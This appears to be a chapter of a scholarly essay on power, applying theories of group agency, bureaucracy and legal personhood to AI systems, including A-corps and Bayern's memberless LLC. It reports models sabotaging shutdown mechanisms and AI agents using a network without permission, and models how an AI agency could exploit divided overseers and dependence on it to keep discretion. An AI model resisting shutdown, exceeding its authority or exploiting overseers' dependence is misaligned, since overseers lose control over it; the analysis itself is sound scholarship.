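Lukes and Haglund argued that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business. If that counts as power, it is hard for Lukes to deny that thousands of families who move to the suburbs for their own reasons have power too. He could reply that a large investor can make a difference alone and a single family cannot, but then small investors would have no power either.

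Counting all these residents and investors as powerful would still leave out the housing market itself. The market has no preferences, so the welcome test cannot apply to it. It would count as power only on a view like Hayward's.

### AI systems whose preferences others anticipate

The table compares what four conceptions of power imply: Dowding's, Abizadeh's, Lukes's and Hayward's, in that order. It assumes that the firm is a group agent and that the government wants the firm to stay.

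| What power requires | A firm that could leave | A market | An AI system that favours some outcomes | An AI system that favours none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability to change others' incentives deliberately | Yes, but what it gets without trying is luck | No | Yes, if it has this ability | No |
| Outcomes that depend on what an agent favours | Yes, if policy follows its preferences | No | Yes, if it is an agent and people act on its preferences | No |
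| An agent that could have acted otherwise and made a difference | Yes, if it has a real choice | No | Only if it meets this condition | No |
| Social limits on people's freedom that people could remedy | Yes, as part of such limits | Yes | Yes, as part of such limits | Yes, as part of such limits |

Elicitory power helps the argument from precedent because it means an agent needs fewer features to hold power. The figurehead godfather has power though he cannot punish anyone, and the old godfather has it though he can hardly do anything. If a firm can have power in the same way, so could an AI system that made no threats and did not intend to influence anyone. The system would still need preferences, and people would have to act on them.

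They would also have to get those preferences right. The godfather can still get what he wants if his henchmen are wrong about whether he would punish them, but if they are wrong about what he wants, he will get it only by accident. Suppose the health ministry's AI system rejects proposals to close hospital wards only because they are too long for it to process. If ministers think it cares about patients and stop proposing closures, they are responding to a preference it does not have.

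One could test whether policy follows an AI system's preferences by changing what the system favours and nothing else. Nobody can do this precisely to a corporation, but a developer could try it by retraining a copy of the system. Retraining might change other things too. Still, if ministers learned that the retrained copy favoured closing small wards and then began to propose closures, that would be evidence that policy does follow the system's preferences.

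But the test cannot show that the system is an agent. A family whose thermostat is set to 17 degrees may put on jumpers before the house gets cold, and they would dress differently if the setting were higher. The thermostat still has no power over the family, because its setting is not a preference. Abizadeh uses "preference" to mean an overall ranking of outcomes that an agent can revise in the light of reasons. Such a preference involves more than the goals in List's definition of an agent, so an AI system might meet that definition and still lack the kind of preference that elicitory power requires.

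The devout tyrant has power over his subjects even though he cares only about obeying his adviser. His case suggests that an AI system that wanted only to follow instructions could also have power of its own, rather than being just a tool. It could have agential power over the people its work affected if it were an agent, favoured carrying out its instructions effectively and acted for that reason. Whoever gave the instructions would also have power.

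A system whose preferences follow its users' decisions is more like the courtier. It would constantly get what it wanted, but only because it had learned to want what its users had already chosen.

For Lukes, it would matter whether the system could have accepted the ward closures and whether accepting them would have changed anything. If the law forbade the closures, so that any other AI system would have refused too, the refusal would come from the structure the ministry worked in. The system would then be like the tractor driver in Steinbeck's story, whom another driver would replace. If other systems would have agreed, the refusal made a difference, but the choice may have been the developer's rather than the system's.

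On Hayward's view, we could study an AI system as part of power relations without first settling any of this. Suppose a mortgage lender uses software to score neighbourhoods, and the software gives low scores to areas where the old federal programme refused to insure loans. Builders expect the low scores and build elsewhere. The software has no preferences, but it helps limit where people can live, and people could change it.

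The housing market is the precedent for this case, and would be even if firms had no power of their own. But it supports only the claim that AI systems can be part of a structure that constrains people. A resident who wanted better scores from a lender's software would have no reason to bargain with the software and would do better to approach the lender or its regulator.

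## States and bureaucracies as holders of power

The regulator is an agency of a state. Legislators gave it power over the lender by passing a law, and unelected officials now use that power. The holder of such power might be the state, the agency, or only the officials.

### Hobbes's artificial person

Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself like a watch, and called it an "Artificiall Man". In chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he explained how this artificial man acts. A person, in his sense, is anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of someone or something he represents. A man who acts for himself is a natural person, and one who represents another is an artificial person. Hobbes calls the representative the actor. The author is whoever owns the action and so has to answer for it. If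 the author has given permission, the actor acts by authority, and a contract he signs binds the author as if the author had signed it, unless the actor has exceeded his commission.

On this account, a crowd is many people until each member agrees that the same man or assembly will represent them all. They then become one person, but the unity lies in the representative. Every member is an author of whatever the representative does within the commission. When an assembly represents them, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. (The chapter does not consider that a majority can contradict itself, as in the discursive dilemma.)

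On Hobbes's account, a state acts by its subjects' authority, so it can act in their name as well as compel them. Organization alone does not give a group this authority. A gang of robbers can have ranks, a treasury and a captain, and can take a farmer's grain as efficiently as any tax collector, but the farmer has not authorized it. He has authorized the state, so he cannot treat its taxes as theft, and its treaties bind him.

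This makes Hobbes's state an awkward precedent for AI systems that hold power, because the sovereign makes all the decisions and everyone else treats them as the state's. Hobbes thought that a master or an overseer could represent a hospital or a bridge in the same way, and that pagan gods had held property through officers whom the state appointed, although "an idol is nothing". Having a representative does not make a bridge an agent. Likewise, a human could represent an AI system, much as directors represent a company in law, without the system holding any power.

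### The state as a person in world politics

Scholars of international relations often write about what states want and believe. Most would say, if pressed, that states are only "as if" persons and that the real actors are the people inside them. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) argues that states really are persons in one sense, because they are intentional actors with beliefs, goals and the ability to choose between means. He reasons, much as List does for groups in general, that it would be a miracle if theories that treat states as actors worked so well when no such actors existed.

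Wendt also gives five reasons why one cannot reduce a state's intentions to those of individuals:

- The reduction is circular. It would have to refer to the state's citizens, and nobody is a citizen without a state.
- A group can intend something that no member intends, because members may go along out of solidarity, fear or respect for a voting rule.
- An intention such as the American plan to invade Iraq does not depend much on which individuals share it, and a state can survive the replacement of its entire population.
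- States impose sanctions and fight wars, which no individual can do alone.
- One can only intend what one can control, and no individual controls what a state does.

Wendt calls the fourth reason arguably decisive, but individuals can hold a power jointly, so it proves no more than Simpson's three nuclear keys did. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Words such as "minister" and "border guard" also presuppose a state, so a reductionist has to replace them all with descriptions of what people accept about one another. Ludwig's account of status roles suggests how to do this.

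War also provides Wendt's best example of a state with a mind of its own. In a modern war, thousands of people each know their own task and nobody knows every task, yet together they can fight it. Wendt describes this as one cognitive system spread over many people. He accepts that the system depends on them, and he cites the collapse of the Soviet Union to show that they can stop sustaining it. He also denies that states are conscious, at least if everything that exists is physical. He thinks intentionality does not depend on what a thing is made of, so his argument supports the claim that an agent can hold power without consciousness, but not that it can do so without people.

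The main objection is that real states are seldom so unified. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. In the dispute over Claude, for example, the Pentagon punished Anthropic and a federal judge ruled the punishment illegal. Both are part of the American state, so it is hard to say what that state wanted. Wendt could reasonably answer that a person with conflicting aims is still a person, but this makes a state's agency a matter of degree, strongest where one authority can bind the rest. Wendt himself considers the European Union less capable of agency than a state because it is decentralized.

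People distrust the idea of a perfectly unified state on moral grounds, because those who speak for "the state" can use it to silence citizens who disagree. Wendt acknowledges that fascists used the idea that the state is an organism. He answers that liberals need a moral argument for putting individuals first and cannot rely on the claim that states are unreal.

### Weber's living machine

A single government agency may be more unified than the state it belongs to. The classic account of how agencies work is the chapter "Bureaucracy" in Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call what he describes an ideal type, a pure model to compare real administrations with.

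In a tax office that fits the model, regulations define each official's responsibilities. Lower offices answer to higher ones, and taxpayers can appeal to the higher offices. Officials decide cases by general rules and record them in files. They have specialist training, work full time for a salary, and own neither their posts nor the office's money. They are loyal to the purpose of the office rather than to a particular master. When an official leaves, a successor takes over the files and applies the same rules.

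Weber compared the advantage of bureaucracy over older kinds of administration to that of machines over handwork. In *Parliament and Government in Germany*, an essay from the First World War, he called a factory machine "congealed spirit" because human thought has gone into it and it now sets the pace of the workers' day. Human thought has also gone into a bureaucracy's rules, specialized tasks and ranks, but its parts are people, so Weber called it a living machine. He feared that the two kinds of machine together might leave people as powerless as the slaves of ancient Egypt.

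A bureaucracy will work for almost anyone. Weber observed that an occupying army only has to replace the top officials, and the rest carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor in 1890, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on too. These examples make a bureaucracy look like a tool that gives power to whoever controls it.

### Why experts can outmanoeuvre their masters

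But Weber also thought that a fully developed bureaucracy normally has overwhelming power of its own. A political master dealing with trained officials is "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, a parliament or the people. Officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and they prefer a badly informed parliament. Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

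An absolute monarch is especially badly placed to know what his officials are doing. A constitutional king can learn this from parliament and public criticism, but an absolute one has to rely on reports from other officials. He may believe that he governs in person while his officials exercise power in his name.

Officials' expertise gives them more power to block a change than to start one, so it is consistent to hold that a bureaucracy will serve any conqueror and that it can defeat its own king. An occupier mostly needs officials to go on collecting taxes and running the railways, which they already know how to do. Frederick wanted his officials to change how they worked, and he had no independent way to find out whether they had.

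Weber thought that the state's need for officials was not enough to make them powerful. Slaves were indispensable in economies where free men refused to work, yet they had no power. A monarch can also limit officials' power by replacing inconvenient ones, if plenty of others want their jobs, or by gathering experts in a council and using each to check the rest. Private firms often know their own business better than the officials who regulate them, because the firms lose money when they make mistakes.

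None of this requires the bureaucracy to be a group agent. Frederick's officials may each have ignored his decrees for their own reasons, just as the families who moved to the suburbs each moved for theirs. The case that an organization itself holds power is stronger when it has a procedure for deciding on a policy and then issues that policy as a rule.

### An agency and two chambers

A simple model shows how such an agency can gain power even if it keeps nothing secret. In the model, a law allows an agency to set the limit on a pollutant, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (the strictest). The lower chamber of the legislature prefers 2, the upper chamber prefers 6 and the agency prefers 9, and each wants the limit to be as close as possible to its preference. The agency moves first, and its policy stands unless both chambers agree on a replacement.

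If the agency sets the policy at 9, the chambers will overrule it. The lower chamber prefers 2 and the upper chamber prefers 6, so both would gain from any policy between 3 and 9. If the agency sets 7, both would still gain by moving to 6. But if it sets 6, the upper chamber has exactly what it wants and will not agree to any change. The lower chamber would prefer a laxer policy but cannot change it alone. The agency can therefore set 6 without being overruled.

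Any policy from 2 to 6 is safe in the same way, since a move in either direction would make one chamber worse off. The agency picks the safe policy it likes best, so its room for manoeuvre depends on how far apart its overseers are:

| Who must agree to overrule the agency | Policies that stand | What an agency at 9 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers at 2 and 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| Both chambers at 4 | Only 4 | 4 |
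| Chambers at 2 and 6, and a president at 8 | 2 to 8 | 8 |
| Chambers at 2 and 10 | 2 to 10 | 9 |

The legislature gave the agency its authority, but part of the power is now the agency's own. If the chambers had written the limit themselves, they might have compromised on 4. Now that they have delegated the decision, neither chamber can take it back without the other. Policy also depends on what the agency favours, as Abizadeh's welcome test requires. An agency that preferred 3 would set 3, and one that preferred 0 would set 2. By the same test, the agency's power is limited, because it would still set 6 if it came to prefer 7 instead of 9.

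Secrecy of the kind Weber described would give the agency more discretion. If only its scientists can tell how strict a limit really is, they may be able to set one with a strictness of 7 and describe it as a 6.

### How much control legislatures keep

Bureaucratic drift is political scientists' term for the gap between what a legislature wants and what an agency does. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) covers two ways to reduce it: limiting the agency's discretion and requiring it to follow set procedures. Legislatures accept some drift because fixed laws also have problems. Callander and Krehbiel point out that a policy's consequences change as the world does, and that chambers that disagree may be unable to update the policy.

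The U.S. Congress's strongest tool is probably its control of spending. *The Political Economy of Law*, a survey by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast writing as McNollgast, describes how Congress can undo a president's order by forbidding spending on it. The president can veto the spending bill, but a veto is a poor way to get more money. In the model, suppose that the agency's funds run out every year unless both chambers renew them, and that without funds there is no limit. The lower chamber, whose preferred limit is 2, would rather have no limit than one above 4, so the agency has to come down from 6 to 4. The agency now needs both chambers to accept its policy, whereas before it was safe if either one was content with it.

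McNollgast also cite a case in which politicians overrode the experts. While NASA was developing the space shuttle, contractors and supporters of manned flight wanted an early first launch, and Congress pressed for one. The shuttle's managers thought it was unsafe and economically unsound, but it went into operation anyway. These decisions contributed to the *Challenger* disaster. The managers knew more than Congress did, as Weber would have expected, but they could not use that knowledge to prevail.

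MacDonald (2009) argues that legislators also plan for drift by giving agencies less authority when they disagree with the executive about policy, since a president could use an agency's discretion against them. Actual control is hard to measure because agencies that Congress rarely overrules may be obedient, or may be getting as much as they can without provoking it. In the model, an agency that prefers 6 behaves the same way as one that prefers 9.

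Telling them apart requires a measure of what the agency wants that doesn't depend on what it does. Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2012), in *Separated Powers in the United States*, say that the lack of such measures had held back research, and they propose a way to estimate the ideological positions of agencies and individual officials. The evidence rules out the extreme view that legislatures are helpless, but agencies may still have substantial power when their overseers are divided.

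### Runciman's line of artificial agents

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, treats modern states and corporations as the first in a series of artificial agents that now includes AI. In his account, people have been building superhuman versions of themselves since the seventeenth century. States and corporations helped make much of humanity richer and longer-lived. He calls this transformation the First Singularity, and AI may bring about a second. States and corporations can also be copied, because they work "regardless of the people and places they have to work with". He notes that Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous modern states, though they have little else in common.

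Runciman also calls states and corporations the begetters of AI, because their power made it possible to build thinking machines. That is true, but it does not show that AI systems resemble them, since states also built lighthouses, which do not resemble states.

Runciman calls Hobbes's Leviathan an "artificial agent", one that can make more happen than we can but doesn't think better than we do. He decides that it isn't a robot, because nobody can see or touch it, or an AI, because Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence and thought that people tended to be stupider in groups than alone.

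Runciman says that groups and machines can act without thinking, as a thermostat does. But a thermostat holds no more power than the tractor did. If the state is the kind of agent that can hold power, the comparison requires it to have something like a collective mind. Runciman thinks that states and corporations must have some quality that cannot be reduced to their members. He leaves open whether this quality is a mind, a will or "a big, clunking fist", but a fist would not be enough to support the comparison.

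Reviewers of David Runciman's *The Handover* have raised other doubts. Smith warns in *Cyborgs Old & New* that there may be only a generation in which to set up norms for AI. If so, states are a poor guide to timing, since people have had centuries to learn how to restrain them. Kirkus Reviews stresses that AI systems are unlikely to dominate the world without help from corporations and governments, which suggests that these organizations matter more as sponsors of powerful AI than as precedents for it.

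Runciman grants that states and corporations have never entirely escaped "their human origins and make-up". The rival to the argument from precedent is based on this difference between them and AI systems, which a long history of artificial agents does not remove.

### Putting an AI system in the agency's place

The same model would apply if the two chambers let an AI system set the pollution limit and its decisions had the force of law until both chambers agreed to replace them. The model requires an agency with a preference, the ability to set a policy that stands by default, and overseers who disagree, but the agency doesn't have to be human. An AI system that preferred a limit of 9 and understood the legislature could set 6 for the same reason the agency did.

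The preference is a given in this model, however. An agency's preference comes from the people who work there and the purpose they serve, while an AI system's may come from whoever trained or instructed it. If a minister tells the system to make the limit as strict as it can without being overruled, it will also set 6, but the minister will have chosen the strictness. If the developer can retrain the system without asking either chamber, the developer can move the limit anywhere between 2 and 6. The developer would then hold much of the discretion that the chambers gave away. The model also assumes that inspectors and courts will treat the limit as valid, which depends on people and on the law that authorized the limit.

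Weber's account of expertise carries over more directly to AI systems. Legislators who can judge an AI system only by its own reports are in the same position as the absolute monarch. They could consult a second system, as monarchs used one expert to check another, but a copy of the first would probably repeat its mistakes. Monarchs could also control officials because others wanted their posts, but this remedy would fail with an AI system that did not care about keeping its post or being promoted.

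The legislature could still make the delegation lapse every year unless both chambers renewed it. As with the agency's budget, that would bring the limit down from 6 to 4, but only if the lower chamber was really willing to let the delegation lapse. If the environment ministry had come to use the same system for all its work, the lower chamber might consider switching it off as bad as a limit of 7. It would then renew the system's authority at any limit up to 7, and the system could set the limit back to 6.

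## Legal personhood for corporations and for AI systems

The AI system that sets the pollution limit can do so only because a statute makes its decisions binding. It cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. A corporation can do all three because it is a legal person. Legislatures can give companies this status, and they could give it to an AI system too. Whether that would give the system power depends on what legal personhood gives corporations and on who benefits from it.

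### What a corporation gains

Volkswagen's factories belong to the company, not to its shareholders. If a member of the Porsche family went bankrupt, creditors could take that person's shares but not an assembly line. Volkswagen can make contracts, which still bind it after the executive who signed them has retired. It can sue, and others can sue it even if nobody can identify the employee who caused the harm. It can also outlive all its members.

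Most business corporations also have limited liability, so shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. This privilege is separate from legal personhood. From 1844, English investors could create a company by registering it, but they could not get limited liability this way until 1855.

In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords held unanimously that a company was a different person from the man who owned nearly all its shares, and that its debts were its own. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had sold his London business in 1892 to a company he had just set up. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he held the other 20,001. The company paid him partly in shares and partly by promising him £10,000, secured on its assets. It soon failed. What remained went towards the secured debt, and the ordinary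 creditors got nothing. The liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. Two lower courts found against Salomon before the House of Lords ruled in his favour.

The legal separation between a company and its owner can also hurt the owner. In 1925 the House of Lords ruled that a landowner named Macaura could not claim insurance for burned timber because he had sold it to his own company and then insured it in his own name.

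Salomon's company had no goals except his, so it was not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The law had created a new person, but Salomon was the one who gained power, because he could run a business without risking the rest of his wealth and could be repaid before the company's suppliers when it failed.

Courts can also use legal personhood as a basis for granting further powers. In 2008 Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, through video-on-demand. A federal statute barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts out of their general funds shortly before an election, and allowed them to pay only through a separate committee funded by voluntary contributions. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Corporations may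 now spend unlimited amounts of their own money on political speech if they do not coordinate with a candidate, but they still may not give money directly to candidates for federal office.

Corporations had already been legal persons for centuries when the decision let them use their wealth in a new way. The majority reasoned partly that a corporation is an association of citizens, who keep their right to speak when they act together. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that corporations have no beliefs, feelings or desires.

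### Three theories and Dewey's objection

The two sides in *Citizens United* drew on an old dispute about what a corporation is. According to the fiction theory, a corporation is a person only because the law treats it as one. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* the traditional view that this theory comes from Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on canon law explained how monasteries could have rights. He stressed that a monastery has no soul, so its rights differ in kind from those of a human being. In *Dartmouth College* (1819), the US Supreme Court called a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

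On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a number of people who have agreed to act together, and its name is shorthand for their agreements. On the real-entity theory, which the German jurist Otto von Gierke defended, a corporation is a group with a life and will of its own, and the law merely recognises it. These two theories resemble reduction and realism about group agency. The fiction theory is compatible with both, because something can be a legal person whether or not it is an agent.

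John Dewey argued in "The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality" (1926) that the law needs none of these theories. He thought that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, and that it need only mean something that bears rights and duties. A court deciding whether people can sue a trade union should ask what would follow for workers, employers and the public, and need not settle whether unions have real personalities. Dewey pointed out that judges had long decided cases without agreeing on a theory, and that theory had "more than once operated to hinder rather than facilitate" their decisions (quoted in Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths*).

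Dewey also observed that people had used each theory for opposite purposes. In *Dartmouth College*, the Supreme Court described the corporation as an artificial being and stopped New Hampshire from rewriting the college's charter, but the idea that a corporation exists only because the state created it could also support the state's power to change it. The aggregate theory helped the majority in *Citizens United* to free corporate political spending, but a shareholder who dislikes a company's politics could use it to argue that the company should not spend the members' money on politics.

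If Dewey is right, company law provides very little support for the first premise of the argument from precedent. Courts treat Volkswagen as a person because it is useful to, and they would still do it even if eliminativists were right that groups are not agents. By the same reasoning, a court's refusal to treat an AI system as a person would not show that the system is not an agent.

But the consequences that Dewey wanted courts to consider can depend on what an entity is like. A fine deters only something that can foresee it and act to avoid it. So a lawmaker deciding whether punishing an AI system would work has to ask whether the system is an agent, even if answering that question doesn't require a theory of personality.

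### Legal persons, agents and moral status

Being a legal person also differs from having moral status. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. The three properties can come apart in almost any combination:

| | Legal person? | Agent? | Moral status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salomon's company | Yes | Not apart from Salomon | No |
| New Zealand's Whanganui River | Yes | No | Disputed |
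| A newborn baby | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| An enslaved adult in ancient Rome | No | Yes | Yes |

New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two human guardians act for it, just as an overseer acts for the bridge in Hobbes's example.

Chesterman divides the reasons for granting legal personality into instrumental and inherent ones. Corporations have it for instrumental reasons, since it simplifies business and makes clear who owes what, while human beings have it because they deserve it. Corporations are therefore a precedent only for instrumental arguments about AI. Someone who thinks an AI system deserves rights because it is conscious has to argue from human beings or animals instead.

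The legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered both kinds of reason in "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992). His first thought experiment was about a trustee, who looks after money for someone else's benefit. At first, a human trustee consults a program about investments. Later, the program does nearly all the work and the human rarely intervenes. Finally, someone setting up a trust wants the program to run it without a human trustee.

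One objection to a program serving as trustee is that it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged the money. Solum answered that the program could carry insurance. Another objection, which was stronger in 1992 than it is now, is that a program could not exercise judgment about events the trust's terms did not provide for.

In the second thought experiment, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake, such as a right not to be property. Solum thought there would be good reason to treat it as a person, even without a human body, if it behaved like one and cognitive science showed that the behaviour came from processes like those in human minds. The trustee does not have to meet this standard, because it could control the beneficiaries' money without feeling anything.

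### A company without members

In 2015 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already let software control a company. (Bayern's article is "The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems".) A Delaware corporation would not do, because its directors have to be human beings. But a limited liability company, or LLC, can arrange its management almost however its members like. Bayern's construction has four steps:

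1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, which is the LLC's internal constitution. It provides that the LLC will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

The program does not become a legal person. The LLC is the person, and it owns the program that controls it.

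The main difficulty is the last step, when the company loses its last member. Under the uniform act on which many states have modelled their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that an operating agreement can replace. The wording may allow that reading, but a judge could reasonably doubt it, because legislators probably meant to give a company time to find a new member, not to permit companies that would never have another. It is also unclear what keeps the operating agreement in force, since it is an agreement among members and there are none left. In a variant of the scheme, two LLCs own each other so neither lacks a member, but a court might see this as a trick to get around the rule.

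Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because Delaware's rules involve various "human touches", Government Technology reported. In Bayern's scheme, however, a human starts the company and then leaves.

If the scheme worked, the company would have no members, so a reductionist could not give the most familiar explanation of a company's power, that it is only the power of its members. The reductionist would have to explain the power through the bankers, customers and judges who dealt with the company as if it were an ordinary one.

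### Why Chesterman rejects the corporate analogy

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. He argues that corporations are not a good precedent because they are made up of human beings, to whom their decisions can ultimately be traced. An AI system is an artefact, and even the people who built it may not understand its behaviour.

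Chesterman's main worry is that people would use an AI person to avoid blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. If a self-driving car were such a person, its manufacturer could tell the victim of a crash to sue the car, which owns nothing. Shareholders already sometimes use companies to commit fraud, and courts can then "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay. He expects that giving engineers and developers a similar shield would make the problem worse.

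He also doesn't think AI systems need personhood to do business. American law has long let software make contracts on behalf of its users, and treats the software's mistakes as the users' own. He would rather make programs easier to trace, impose strict duties of oversight and require money to be available for victims.

These are good reasons not to make a machine with no assets liable for the damage it causes. They are weaker reasons to deny that an AI system can hold power. Being able to trace a company's decisions to people helps a court decide whom to blame, but a power still exists when its source is hard to trace. The contrast with corporations is also less sharp in practice, since courts often hold a company liable because they cannot identify the employee at fault.

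Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and followed the usual rules. His argument is therefore stronger against Bayern's company, which has no human left to hold to account, than against an AI-managed company with identifiable human owners.

### How many AI systems are there?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose such a company in *How to Count AIs*. They begin with the problem that nobody knows where one AI agent ends and the next begins. Corporations do not have this problem.

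In their example, a man asks an AI assistant to improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends cheap open-source agents to look for nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and none of the other systems admits approving the connection. The assistant and its copies might count as one agent or eighteen, and all the systems together as one or dozens.

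Part of the problem is connecting each action to a human who may be responsible for it, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Thick identity means sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs this too, because users cannot watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, punishing only Walmart would not be enough.

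They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the law should look at goals when deciding what counts as one agent. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. To deter them in that case, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

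Copies of an AI system could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested whether AI models would resist shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. That is possible, but the warning might instead have prompted the models to imitate stories about computers that fight to survive.

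### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, instead of trying to count the agents directly. The A-corp would own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it.

A public registry would list each A-corp and its owners. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key when the A-corp was created, and could then give other systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission against the registry before doing business. Anything a system did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not argue in its defense that one of its copies had overstepped. In the example of the slow connection, investigators could trace the approval to an A-corp and its owner even after the agents involved had disappeared.

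The A-corp is also supposed to solve the harder problem of thick identity, through incentives and selection. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and it loses them if another system wastes the A-corp's assets or gets it sued, so it will share full control only with systems that have the same goals. Selection reinforces this, because managers that share control with the wrong systems will run out of money, and the A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose parts work towards the same ends. Courts could then fine an A-corp without knowing how many copies it contained, just as they fine a company without studying its staff.

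If this worked, an A-corp would be a group agent managed entirely by machines, and registration would give it a stable identity as the holder of assets and debts. It would resemble Volkswagen much more than a single chatbot does. But the mechanism works only on systems whose goals depend on the A-corp's future. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to protect next year's budget. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might also take out all the assets and close the company, leaving the AI with nothing to lose. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

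Another problem is that limited liability can protect an owner who splits a business into companies with little insurance, as human businesses have already shown. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man run over by a New York taxi sued the shareholder behind ten companies, each of which owned two cabs and had only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that splitting up the business this way was not enough to make the shareholder personally liable.

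Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide a business into many units that each hold very little money. Many units may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. If a thousand units each held $10,000 and the same defect made each cause $200,000 of harm, victims would have claims of $200 million against assets of $10 million. The model's developer could have prevented the defect, but Zucca calculates that the developer bears only a small share of the cost under current rules.

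Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital requirements to discourage people from creating too many A-corps, and they would let courts pierce the corporate veil more readily than courts do now. Zucca argues that a requirement for each company is little use if the companies can be very small. A rule based on the total assets of companies that share an owner or model would deal with this better.

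### The disempowerment objection

The most serious objection to A-corps is that companies run by AI could gradually acquire much of the economy and leave people with little control over it. Lynn LoPucki had earlier argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be mostly useful for crime. Hoel and Aguirre worry about lawful businesses too. They argue that companies consisting only of machines would begin a shift towards ever more rights for AI systems and less power for people, and they want a human being to keep control of every system.

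Arbel and colleagues reply that one has to compare A-corps with what would happen without them. AI will do a growing share of the economy's work either way, and without A-corps the profits may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Such a tax might discourage work less than a tax on people does, since an AI may not value leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only once it had a record of trustworthy conduct.

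The comparison is fair, because an ordinary company can already leave most of its decisions to AI systems. But the reply depends on governments remaining free to tax and restrict A-corps. If A-corps controlled much of a country's investment, officials would have to consider how the A-corps would respond to a new tax, which would give them the structural power that Lindblom attributed to business. Human owners might still collect dividends, so people could stay rich while losing influence over how the economy developed. Imposing the limits on growth at the start would therefore be safer than relying on voters to add them later.

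### Laws that bar AI personhood and a bill that would get round them

By December 2026, at least four American states had passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI (AGORA, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, 2024). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states with bills of this kind, and some of the bills also declare that AI cannot be conscious. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

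The earliest laws denying AI legal personhood were mainly a reaction to campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and other natural things. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho's law also excludes animals and inanimate objects, and that Utah's mentions the weather. Later supporters have been more concerned with liability, children's relationships with chatbots, and the religious belief that only human beings are made in God's image. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill called AI "a man-made tool" that deserves no more rights than a hammer, as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

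According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. This is a version of the liability argument, and it is close to Chesterman's fear that people would hide behind machines. The argument is strongest where a machine would be held liable for harm in place of a human, and weaker against a scheme like the A-corp, which would make the human owner easier to find.

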